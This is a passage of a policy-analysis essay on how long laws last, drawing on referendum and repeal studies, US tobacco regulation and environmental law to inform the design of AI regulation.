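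Proposals that narrowly lose often succeed later. Most of those that eventually succeeded did so within the first few years or decades. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than places where one barely passed. Campaigners who tried again showed no consistent pattern in what they changed, but voters seemed to respond well to changes.

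Winning therefore makes more difference when nobody would propose the measure again after a loss. Freitas-Groff estimates that for a measure with no second attempt, a successful campaign raises the chance that it is later in force by about 60 percentage points. The estimate assumes that a first victory has the same effect as a later one.

Winning any particular vote also matters less if idea-shapers have built broad agreement. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated measures with more than 55% support and found that passing had about a quarter less effect on whether they were in force 100 years later, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually. This doesn't mean a rule needs broad agreement to survive.

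Referendums may also be unusually hard to reverse. In California, for example, legislators generally need another popular vote to change a law that voters initiated. However, Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums.

### Why people leave the result alone

Zach Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Stanford IRiSS's page on him describes this explanation as "time-varying political interest". An issue reaches the ballot when people care about it unusually strongly, and their interest then tends to return to normal.

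Suppose a state narrowly bans a type of fishing net. Ten years later, the campaigners on both sides have moved on to other causes, and reopening the question would take money, volunteers and a place on the agenda, so the ban stays. If the ban had narrowly failed, the nets would probably have stayed legal for the same reason.

These policies don't seem to last merely because they are trivial. Freitas-Groff rated each measure's impact on a five-point scale and also used forecasts of its effect on public finances, but neither predicted how persistent the measure was. The results also look similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing measures.

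Policy feedback is another possible explanation. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) theorized that a policy encourages its beneficiaries to do things that make it more valuable to them later. For example, a company might build a factory because of a subsidy and then lobby much harder to keep the subsidy. If this were the main reason policies last, support for them should grow after they pass. Freitas-Groff found no sign that it does, or that people change their minds in response to a policy.

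A rule passed now in the hope that it will win people over will probably survive, but perhaps only because few people are thinking about it. Voters can also be stuck for decades with a policy that most of them no longer want. Opponents of regulation benefit in the same way, so a narrow vote to bar states from regulating a technology could last as long as a narrow vote to regulate it.

### When people keep paying attention

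Narrow wins have less lasting effect when the public stays interested. Freitas-Groff found that passing a measure made less lasting difference if it directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the election campaign. The reduction was not dramatic, but his sample contains few issues as bitterly contested as those that prompt national repeal campaigns.

Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, examine the three largest domestic repeal drives since 1900, which targeted Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act. Section 14b lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which limit unions' power to require membership or fees.

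Prohibition is evidence against the theory that broad agreement protects a law. At least 32 states had passed their own bans on alcohol before the Eighteenth Amendment took effect, and the amendment needed approval from two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. One opponent warned that it would start a controversy that would "probably rage for a generation". The country repealed the amendment 14 years after ratifying it. Opponents in Congress had mainly argued that many people would not comply, so the agreement among legislators may not have extended to drinkers.

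The other two repeal drives failed. Democrats called for repealing all or part of Taft–Hartley in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, but section 14b, which lets states pass right-to-work laws, is still in force, and 26 states had such laws by 2023. Even intense and lasting opposition often fails to remove a statute. Mayhew and Yan deliberately picked extreme cases, though, so the one success in three does not show how often repeal drives succeed.

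### What makes Congress undo a law

Federal programs change more often than these famous survivors suggest. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress commonly restructures or ends programs it inherits, especially when its partisan makeup differs a lot from that of the Congress that created them. They studied all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5% chance of being altered or ended, including about a 1% chance of being ended.

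If 4.5% of the remaining unaltered programs change or end each year, about 37% will have done so after ten years. If 1% end outright each year, just under 10% will have ended in that time. The annual risk falls after the first decade, as it does for the repeal of laws.

Ragusa and Birkhead, who found that repeals rarely pass, also studied when major repeals succeeded between 1877 and 2012. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, they explain that repeal becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed the law. The risk is greatest when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority, because it has a backlog of laws it wants to repeal. They estimate that when Republicans took Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had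 already controlled both chambers for a decade. Ragusa notes that control of both Congress and the White House only weakly predicts repeal.

The makeup of the original majority also matters. On a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a law backed by all of one party is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, whatever the total number of votes. This is good evidence for bringing both parties into a coalition, but it doesn't show that they have to share a belief. They may support the law for different reasons, and neither will then gain much by campaigning against it.

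Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) seems to find that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage affected how likely Congress was to amend a law later.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns repeal and the other amendment. A law passed by a diverse coalition may contain vague compromises that Congress has to revisit, but give neither party a reason to repeal it. A united party can write exactly the law it wants, which then stays intact until its opponents are strong enough to attack it. Amendments can also strengthen a law, so frequent amendment could be a good sign for advocates of a technology rule that will need updating.

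None of these studies can show how much difference passing a law made, because they follow enacted laws without comparing them to similar bills that failed. Freitas-Groff tracked failed bills in Congress and found that many later passed in a weaker form. He saw something similar with taxes, which legislators can also set higher or lower to reach a deal. If any later version counts as the bill passing, then passing it the first time may make no lasting difference.

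Suppose a bill requiring independent audits of AI models narrowly fails, and eight years later Congress requires companies to publish their own safety reports. A researcher who counts both as AI safety laws will conclude that the defeat only caused a delay, while someone who thinks the audits were the useful part will conclude that nearly all of the bill's benefit was lost. There is better evidence for smoking laws than for AI on whether passing a weaker law first blocks a stronger one.

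### Laws that lose their working parts

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows major federal reforms after they pass, when their opponents can regroup and fight in the courts, the states and later Congresses. His example on the podcast is the Affordable Care Act, which passed after the book came out. The law survived, but Congress repealed its tax on expensive health plans and its independent board for controlling Medicare costs. The economists who helped design the law had considered such measures among the most important for slowing the growth of health spending. When Patashnik spoke in 2021, 12 states were still refusing to expand Medicaid under the law.

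Patashnik finds that reforms last when they divide their opponents, build groups with a stake in them, or lead companies and consumers to make investments they cannot easily reverse. This appears to conflict with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies do not create their own support, but the two may simply have studied different kinds of policy. Patashnik chose large national reforms, which need defenders because organized opponents are still fighting them. Most state referendums drop out of the news, and the resulting rules don't need defenders once everyone has forgotten them.

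Executive action can sometimes create defenders for a policy. *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) argues that a president's policy can survive a hostile successor if the policy changes the balance of power among interest groups. Its example is the Obama Justice Department's lenient approach to cannabis, which the first Trump administration failed to abandon.

Rules on powerful technologies will often resemble Patashnik's cases more than the fishing-net ban. A company that pays for audits every year is regularly reminded that it would like to stop paying. Strict safety rules also have the scattered benefits and concentrated costs that Patashnik and Kent Weaver, another political scientist, treat as a warning sign. But a minor reporting requirement might escape notice and last for the reasons Freitas-Groff gives.

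### When the technology changes and the rule does not

Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy, or some version of it, was still in place, which is only the first test of durability. A rule can remain law for generations without anyone enforcing it, as happened with the Fifteenth Amendment, which was supposed to protect Black Americans' right to vote.

Fading attention is especially dangerous for a technology rule. It makes opponents less likely to repeal the rule, but also makes supporters less likely to update it or check that the agency still has inspectors. This may not matter much for a ban on a type of fishing net, but a computing threshold like the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act could become useless even if it is never at risk of repeal.

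Suppose the century-old figures of 80% and 40% also applied to an AI rule after 20 years. If only one in ten surviving rules still did its job, passing the rule would raise the chance of having a working rule by 4 points instead of 40. Nobody knows the right fraction for AI. Freitas-Groff did not have enough measures in any single area, such as pollution regulation, to tell whether that area differs from the others, and he suggests that technological change may limit the effects of some policies more than politics does.

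When a rule will be useful only for a short time, winning early is more valuable relative to winning late. Suppose a rule will be obsolete ten years from now. Passing it today gives ten useful years, while passing it after a five-year delay gives only five. If the rule would instead stay useful for a century, the same delay would remove only 5% of its useful time. People who expect a technology to change quickly therefore have less reason to care about the 100-year result and more reason to care about how soon a defeated measure would return.

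Lawmakers could force themselves to update a rule by giving it an expiry date, but each renewal would give opponents another chance to end it. Patashnik would save early expiry dates for programs whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental care for older people. For programs with scattered beneficiaries, he recommends aiming for at least ten years before expiry.

An office that keeps thresholds current, like the one proposed in the Center for AI Policy's bill, would avoid fights over renewal but would need a reliable budget. Stuart Kasdin found that programs Congress funds year by year are the most likely to end, while those with their own source of income tend to last longer. He studied spending programs, not regulators, but the result suggests that fees paid by AI developers would protect inspections better than an annual appropriation.

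## Tobacco: does a weak rule now prevent a strong one later?

American smoking laws are a good test of lock-in because states and cities passed thousands of them, of very different strengths, over forty years. They are also a test of both routes to regulation. By 1970 scientists had persuaded most Americans that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress had done little about it. The rules that cleared smoke from offices and restaurants came later, and volunteers campaigning town by town won many of the early ones.

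### A strong report and a weak law

On January 11, 1964, an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee reviewed existing studies rather than doing new research, and put the government's authority behind their conclusion. *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson, 1999) describes how, within a week, the FTC moved to require warnings on cigarette packs, and several state legislatures took up labeling laws.

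Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and barred states from requiring anything stricter. Over the next eleven years, Congress also exempted tobacco from five other laws, including those on hazardous and toxic substances.

Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, think the tobacco industry won when Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1970. Stations that ran cigarette advertisements had to give free time to antismoking messages, which were affecting viewers more than the advertisements were. The ban removed both, and the companies moved their advertising elsewhere. The paper is just as critical of the 1965 law that required warnings on cigarette packs. That law kept states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising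 until 2009, and the warnings gave companies a defense in court when smokers sued.

The 1965 law is a fairly clear case of lock-in, since the FTC was ready to impose stronger rules and Congress stopped it. But the law also required the Surgeon General to report every year on the health effects of smoking. Few people noticed that clause at the time, and Nathanson thinks the reports did a great deal to build the antismoking movement, which helped prepare the way for stronger rules.

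### Town by town

Between 1954 and 1970, the share of Americans who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41% to 70%. This created little demand for regulation, because people tended to see smoking as the smoker's own choice. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the 1964 Surgeon General's report. The American Cancer Society, a large and wealthy charity, said that people should have the facts and decide for themselves. It avoided attacking the companies until the 1980s, partly because its branches in tobacco-growing states feared losing donations.

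In 1971 Clara Gouin, a Maryland mother who blamed cigarettes for her father's death at 57, invited friends from her neighborhood and church to her living room and founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). It wanted nonsmokers to stand up for themselves against other people's smoke, and "to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would quit". The local lung association lent her space, a mimeograph machine and a mailing list that reached its counterparts across the country. By 1974 GASP had 56 American chapters, though Gouin's own budget never exceeded $10,000 a year. The chapters began with easy targets, such as doctors' offices and the meeting rooms of environmental groups.

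The California chapters narrowly lost statewide ballot initiatives in 1978 and 1980, but they won locally in Berkeley in 1977 and Los Altos in 1979. They concluded that the tobacco companies could beat them in a statewide campaign but had much less influence over city councils, so they turned to the cities. By 1993 more than 500 American communities had some kind of smoking rule, nearly all passed since 1980.

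This was coalition politics, but it was slow. Activists had to find allies in each town and drew on lung associations, environmentalists and, in California, the state chapter of the Cancer Society. Their alliance had gaps. Wealthier California counties acted first, and in 1995 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, still opposed a federal rule on smoking at work.

The campaign also changed what people believed. In 1974, 46% of Americans thought smoking was hazardous to nonsmokers, and by 1987, 81% did. Scientists did not lead this change, since the Surgeon General first devoted a whole report to secondhand smoke in 1986, fifteen years after GASP began. Nathanson argues that people need little proof to reject a risk that somebody else imposes on them, and that they already knew smoke harmed smokers. She also cites Kenneth Warner, who took account of taxes and news coverage in a 1981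 study and concluded that falling cigarette consumption and the new laws probably both reflected a spreading "nonsmoking ethos". If so, the change in norms was partly a cause of the laws, and the laws don't deserve all the credit for it.

*The Implementation and Enforcement of Tobacco Control Laws* (Jacobson and Wasserman, 1999) examined seven states and nineteen localities and found that agencies rarely enforced the clean-air laws. Most people obeyed them anyway, because ideas about where it was acceptable to smoke had changed. For the laws against selling cigarettes to teenagers, however, officials had to keep checking shops. Safety rules for a company's laboratory would probably need similar checks, since no bystander is there to object to a violation.

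### Weak state laws that tied cities' hands

In 1978 a polling firm told the tobacco industry's trade association that the nonsmokers' movement was the greatest single danger to the business. The companies could not easily fight in hundreds of towns, so they lobbied state legislatures for smoking laws that were full of exemptions and barred cities from doing more. Such bills often appeared soon after the first cities in a state had acted, and they became much more common in the 1990s. The moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have blocked states in a similar way, without even a weak federal rule in return.

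Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, counted 18 states with preemption at the end of 2001. They scored each state by how many kinds of places its preemption covered and how long it had lasted. Then they compared the scores with answers to a large national survey, adjusting for cigarette taxes, region, spending on tobacco control and the strength of the state's own smoking law.

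Smokers in the preemption states were less likely to support smoke-free rules. Indoor workers there were also less likely to have a smoke-free workplace, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. States without preemption averaged 81 local ordinances, compared with 35 in states with it, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the gap could be due to chance.

States that passed preemption may already have been friendlier to smoking, and no adjustment can fully rule that out. But preemption could plausibly affect attitudes by preventing fights over city ordinances, which get the subject into the local news. Mowery and colleagues also cite several studies in which support for smoke-free places grew after a law took effect, especially among smokers.

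Freitas-Groff found no such growth in support for the policies in his referendums, probably because most voters never think again about the rules they approved, whereas smokers encounter a restaurant ban whenever they eat out. Even a visible law may not be enough to change attitudes, though. France restricted smoking in public places in 1976 and again in 1990, but Nathanson saw relatively little change in French smoking culture by the end of the 1990s.

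Preemption has been hard to remove. According to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, 18 states preempted local rules on smoke-free workplaces at some point between 1999 and 2021, and 11 of them did so for the whole period. Delaware became the first state to repeal such a provision in 2002, and eight more had done so by the end of 2011, some while passing a strong statewide law.

### How often did weak laws get stronger?

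Even without preemption, a weak law might hinder a stronger one if politicians and campaigners treat the problem as solved. The largest study of this question, *The pattern of indoor smoking restriction law transitions, 1970-2009* (Sanders-Jackson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), counted how often states and localities moved between levels of restriction, which ranged from no law to completely smoke-free. It used a database kept by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, the successor to California's GASP chapters, that covers rules for government workplaces, private workplaces, restaurants and bars.

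Most of the moves were from no law to some law. Of 6,648 new local laws, 5,148 (77%) never changed in strength during the period, and neither did 115 of 158 new state laws (73%). Sanders-Jackson and colleagues call the laws "sticky" and advise campaigners to pass a strong law the first time instead of settling for a weak one and hoping to strengthen it later.

The numbers don't support advice that strong. The 77% covers laws of every strength, including those that were already completely smoke-free and could not get stronger. Many of the laws were also new and had had little time to change. Legislators passed 18 in the 1970s and 3,172 in the 2000s. If every law had a 5% chance of changing each year, 77% would be unchanged after five years but only 21% after thirty.

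We also can't tell from the figures what would have happened without the weak laws, which is a bigger gap. In surveys between 1964 and 1987, support for banning smoking in restaurants never rose above 23%. A city that settled for nonsmoking sections in 1980 probably could not have passed a full ban, so its alternative was to wait. Waiting might have kept campaigners motivated, or it might have deprived the city of the experience that made stricter rules acceptable later.

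A better test would copy the method used on referendums and compare cities where a weak ordinance barely passed with cities where one barely failed. If the cities that rejected the weak ordinance were more likely to have full bans twenty years later, that would be evidence of lock-in.

In most places, decades of weak smoking laws did not prevent strong ones. Between 2000 and 2009, 21 states and the District of Columbia banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. US Tobacco Atlas' *Advances in Tobacco Control* reports that 62.8% of Americans live under comprehensive state or local laws. The case for lock-in is much stronger where the weak law also took away other governments' power to act.

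### Two bargains with the cigarette companies

In June 1997, state attorneys general who were suing the cigarette companies announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation. In return, Congress would limit lawsuits against them. Health groups had to decide whether to accept the deal.

Health groups split bitterly over the settlement. Some thought it was the best deal they could get, and others called it a sellout. Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored a bill that was tougher on the companies than the settlement, and the companies turned against it. In June 1998 the bill's supporters fell three votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate in the Senate. A united health movement might have won three more votes, but the companies were lobbying hard and might have stopped the bill anyway.

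That November the states settled directly with the companies, on terms Nathanson thought better than the industry might have expected. The health groups had no direct part in the settlement. The FDA had also tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it could not.

On June 12, 2009, eleven years after McCain's bill failed, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, and so did most of the major health groups. Because of the delay, the companies did not get the protection from lawsuits they had wanted in 1997, which was a large improvement for the health side.

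Glantz and colleagues thought the Act still conceded too much. (Stanton Glantz also co-wrote the smoking-law study, so its advice against weak laws is not independent of this criticism.) The Act banned strawberry and chocolate cigarettes but exempted menthol, the flavor in about 70% of the cigarettes that Black Americans smoked. It barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or removing all the nicotine. It also gave manufacturers and growers three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, three years after a federal judge found that the companies had broken racketeering law, partly by corrupting science.

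They also objected to what Philip Morris would gain. The company had been planning for FDA regulation for more than a decade, as part of a campaign to look responsible. Distrust of the tobacco industry helps keep people from smoking, so anything that repairs the industry's reputation could lead to more deaths. Regulation also tends to preserve the status quo, which suits the company with the largest market share.

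Their last complaint was that health groups did not reopen the bargain in 2009, when Barack Obama was president and Democrats controlled Congress. The groups had negotiated the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to stay in power. They might well have got more by renegotiating, but they would have had to act fast, because the Democrats lost the House in the elections of November 2010.

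### What the 2009 Act has done since

In the seventeen years the Act has been in force, Congress has strengthened federal tobacco law by raising the national age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019 and extending the FDA's authority to synthetic nicotine in 2022. If the 2009 compromise had used up all the political will for regulation, neither change should have happened.

The menthol exemption has mattered as much as the critics feared. The FDA drafted a ban in 2022 and received 175,000 public comments in three months. According to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026), 97% of them were form letters against the ban, and nearly half of those letters used the same wording as campaigns by Reynolds American or Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris. The Biden administration later shelved the ban. The letters may not have been the reason, but opponents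 only needed to stall an agency. If Congress had banned menthol in 2009 along with flavors such as strawberry, opponents would have needed a new law to bring it back.

Preemption worked out better than it had in 1965, because the Act kept national control over how companies make tobacco products but left states and cities free to restrict sales. Massachusetts and California have since banned the sale of menthol cigarettes. Their smokers can still buy menthols in another state, but the lack of a federal ban did not prevent stricter state rules.

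Vapes have been the Act's hardest test. The Act requires companies to get FDA approval before selling a new tobacco product. Glantz and colleagues predicted that its many conditions would give companies grounds to challenge the agency's rules in court for years, and companies have sued. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavored vaping products. The court held that the agency had unlawfully applied a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

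By then the agency was already changing course. In May, Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that looser regulation could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches to market. The agency is still trying to act against foreign products sold illegally, and a rule it proposed in June would make them easier to identify (FDA, 2026). But in September it announced a review of the approval process itself, citing a lawsuit in Texas as one reason (FDA, 2026).

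Some people welcome this. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) argues that the agency routinely misses a legal deadline because of its huge backlog of applications, and that clearing the backlog could help reduce the harm from smoking. The Act makes this problem worse by exempting products that were already on sale on February 15, 2007, so an older cigarette needs no approval but a new vape does. If the vape is less harmful, the law is protecting the more dangerous product from competition. Any approval system for a new technology could make the same mistake by exempting whatever is already in use.

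The FDA's tobacco budget is also subject to drift. It comes from fees that tobacco companies pay, and the law stopped adjusting those fees for inflation after 2019.

The Act's record supports the critics' objections to particular clauses more strongly than the claim that the health groups should have refused the bargain. Refusing it would have left the FDA with no authority over cigarettes unless a better bill had passed within about eighteen months.

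### Why smoking and not guns?

Nathanson compared the campaign against smoking with the one for gun control because they began in similar circumstances. President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 and the Surgeon General's report came less than two months apart. Both events led to calls for federal action, and the two campaigns faced rich and well-connected opponents.

Gun control got much less far. Congress passed a Gun Control Act in 1968 and weakened it in 1986. It passed two further restrictions, the Brady bill in 1993 and a ban on assault weapons in 1994, but the second expired after ten years. Meanwhile 22 states had made it easier to carry a concealed gun by the late 1990s. Nathanson attributes the difference to three things:

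| | Smoking | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| A danger the public believes in | Scientists agreed, and nonsmokers were innocent victims | Scholars disagreed, and about 40% of people thought a gun made a home safer |
| A range of organizations | Cautious health charities and radical local groups | Few local groups, and national groups that competed with one another |
| A vulnerable opponent | Companies with little real grassroots support | The National Rifle Association (NRA), with a large and loyal membership |

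Two cases cannot show which of these mattered most, but changes over time within the gun campaign offer a clue. Scholars were still arguing about guns when Congress passed its two restrictions in 1993 and 1994, but the NRA had lost allies. Its hard line, even on "cop killer" bullets, had driven away most national police organizations, and the police then lobbied for the Brady bill. This suggests that splitting an opponent's allies can work even when experts disagree.

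Similarly, when cigarette companies began buying more tobacco abroad, the growers who had once helped them in Congress became less reliable allies. Documents made public in 1994 revealed that the companies had long known smoking was harmful and addictive. But hundreds of towns had already passed smoking rules, so the documents cannot explain the movement's early success.

Nathanson mentions another important difference between smoking bans and gun laws only in a footnote. A restaurant smoking ban works in one town whatever the neighboring towns do, while people can carry guns in from places with weaker laws. The local route depends on rules that work even if neighboring places don't adopt them. Software rules may be more like gun laws, unless the city or state is a large enough market that companies prefer to follow its rules everywhere.

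### Ending sales by year of birth

In December 2022, New Zealand's Labour government tried to phase out smoking altogether by passing a law that permanently banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. The ban was due to start in 2027, but voters replaced the government in October 2023, and the new coalition repealed the law in February 2024.

Fewer than one in ten New Zealand adults smoked daily by then, but the strong norm against smoking did not save the law. The four-year delay before it took effect probably made repeal easier. In the meantime, the law had opponents, including the shops that sold cigarettes, but no officials enforcing it and no teenagers growing up under it, so the new government could cancel it without disrupting anything.

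Britain has since adopted the same cutoff. A Conservative government proposed the ban in 2023 but called an election before its bill had passed. Labour won and brought the ban back, and the bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From January 1, 2027, nobody may sell tobacco to a person born on or after January 1, 2009. The rules also cover herbal smoking products and cigarette papers (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*).

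*New year, new smokefree future*, by the charity Action on Smoking and Health, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050. For that to happen, the law would have to survive at least five general elections.

It is better protected against repeal than New Zealand's law was. Governments of both main parties have backed it, so neither could easily campaign against it as the other's mistake. It will also have been in force for some time before the next election, due by 2029. The oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it starts, so it takes away nobody's existing right to buy cigarettes. By the election, the only adults it affects will be 20 or under, and a party that promised repeal would gain few votes from them. That is only modest reassurance, because New Zealand's government repealed its ban before it had affected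 anyone.

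## Environmental law: what carries a rule through a hostile government?

A hostile government repealed New Zealand's phase-out of tobacco sales before it took effect. US environmental rules have faced hostile governments repeatedly, under Ronald Reagan in the early 1980s and twice under Donald Trump. Some have lasted more than fifty years, while others didn't last three. This section compares five rules, from the Clean Air Act of 1970 to the clean-energy tax credits of 2022, by how long people had built support for each one beforehand, how broad the majority behind it was, who gained from keeping it, and what is left of it in 2026.

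### A clean air law after twenty years of smog

In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants at levels that protect health, and the Supreme Court later held that the agency may not consider cost when setting these limits. States had to write plans for meeting them. Carmakers had about five years to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90%. Any citizen could sue the agency if it neglected its duties.

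Widespread concern about pollution was still new in 1970. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who put pollution among the top three problems for the government rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. An oil spill fouled California's beaches in 1969, and some 20 million people joined the first Earth Day in April 1970. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to run against him, then competed to propose the tougher law.

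Rachel Carson wrote little about air pollution, though people often trace this concern to *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book about pesticides. The book probably did make readers readier to worry about exhaust, because it showed them that a chemical could spread unseen through soil and water into their own bodies. Its clearest legal result was the 1972 ban on most uses of the pesticide DDT.

Evidence for the Clean Air Act of 1970 had been building since the 1940s. In 1948 trapped factory fumes killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania. A few years later the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that Los Angeles smog formed when sunlight acted on fumes from cars and refineries. Congress began paying for research in 1955 and passed weak laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967. These laws did little to clean the air, but people learned to measure pollution under them, and by 1970 their failure was a good argument for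 a stronger law. The 1967 law also barred every state except California from setting its own emission standards for new cars. Carmakers had wanted this, but it left federal law as the only way to clean up cars in the other 49 states.

So the Act had about twenty years of groundwork, mostly measurement and failed legislation. Nobody had spent those years on the work Hayek recommended, which was converting journalists and teachers to a philosophy.

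The Act survived delays and weakened enforcement. The EPA and Congress postponed the car standards several times, and most new cars didn't meet even the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide until the early 1980s. Reagan's first EPA head, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget and enforcement, but Congress would not weaken the Act, and she resigned in 1983. Emissions of the six most common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020.

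The second Trump administration has had mixed success against the Act's ordinary pollution rules. In 2024 Biden's EPA tightened the limit on soot, which the first Trump administration had left unchanged. After Trump's return, the agency asked a federal appeals court to throw out the new limit. The court refused in June 2026 and also rejected a challenge by industry groups and Republican-led states (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The agency can still replace the limit, but it would need to complete a full rulemaking and defend the new limit on health grounds. The administration had an easier time granting exemptions. A presidential proclamation excused nearly a third of the country's coal-fired power plants from 2024 standards on highly toxic pollutants (Mealey's, 2025, *Federal Judge Upholds Abeyance Of Power Plant Exemption Suit*), so the standards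 are not being enforced at those plants even though the statute is intact.

### The ozone treaty and the company that came around

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms, and one atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the earth from that light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the warning unproven but promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger.

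The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but an international agreement to limit CFCs took another nine years. Meanwhile, a fairly small network of atmospheric scientists, UN officials and staff at American agencies, now one of the standard examples of an epistemic community, agreed on what to measure and wrote joint assessments. In 1985 governments signed a convention that promised cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0.

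DuPont had come out in favor of international limits a year before the signing, for good commercial reasons. American producers feared that Congress or a court would restrict them while their European rivals carried on, and a treaty would bind everyone. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company was well placed to make substitutes, but these would cost more, so nobody would buy them until the law restricted CFCs.

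The economist Bruce Yandle had already described alliances of this kind in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He recalled that both groups liked laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers wanted a day without competitors. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' help while using the Baptists' moral arguments in public.

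In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle extended this idea to durability, arguing that regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. He thought neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions were enough alone. Once a rule is in place, bootleggers care about its details and can rely on Baptists to watch for violations. His favorite example is a 1977 rule that required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did Eastern miners of dirty coal, because the rule removed the main reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

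The ozone treaty fits this theory well, but DuPont's timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the company responded to evidence. DuPont supported limits in 1986, after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988, within two weeks of a scientific panel's report that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. The science made regulation likely, which changed what was profitable.

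Yandle's examples also show that having both groups is not enough. In 1999 he described how corn growers, a renewable-energy division of Enron and natural gas interests all hoped to gain from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Environmentalists supplied the moral case, but the United States never ratified the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's text also helped it last. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost more potential trading partners as others signed. The first version was weak, but unlike the American cigarette labeling law of 1965, it included a procedure for strengthening it. Expert panels had to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If they found that faster cuts were needed, members could speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound every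 member without new ratification. Governments replaced the original 50% cut with a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for rich countries. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

The treaty has since passed the other tests. In 2018 monitoring stations detected more of one banned CFC than the official figures could explain. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. In 2016 members had extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that warm the climate. Trump signed a law in 2020 to reduce them, and the Senate approved the treaty amendment in 2022 with 21 Republican votes. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, was in favor. When the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the US would leave the UN climate convention, it did not withdraw from the ozone treaty.

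### Selling the right to pollute

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began in 1967 with Long Island scientists fighting DDT, so its origins owe much to *Silent Spring*. Twenty years later, it took up an idea that most environmentalists disliked.

Economists had proposed tradable pollution permits in the 1960s. The government caps total emissions, hands out allowances that add up to the cap, and lets companies buy and sell them. Suppose two power plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, and the law requires the total to fall by half. Plant A can cut a ton for $200 and Plant B for $600. If each has to cut 5,000 tons, A pays $1 million and B pays $3 million. If they can trade, A cuts all 10,000 of its tons for $2 million and sells B its 5,000 allowances at $400 each. A breaks even, B pays $2 million instead of $3 million, and the air is just as clean for half the total cost.

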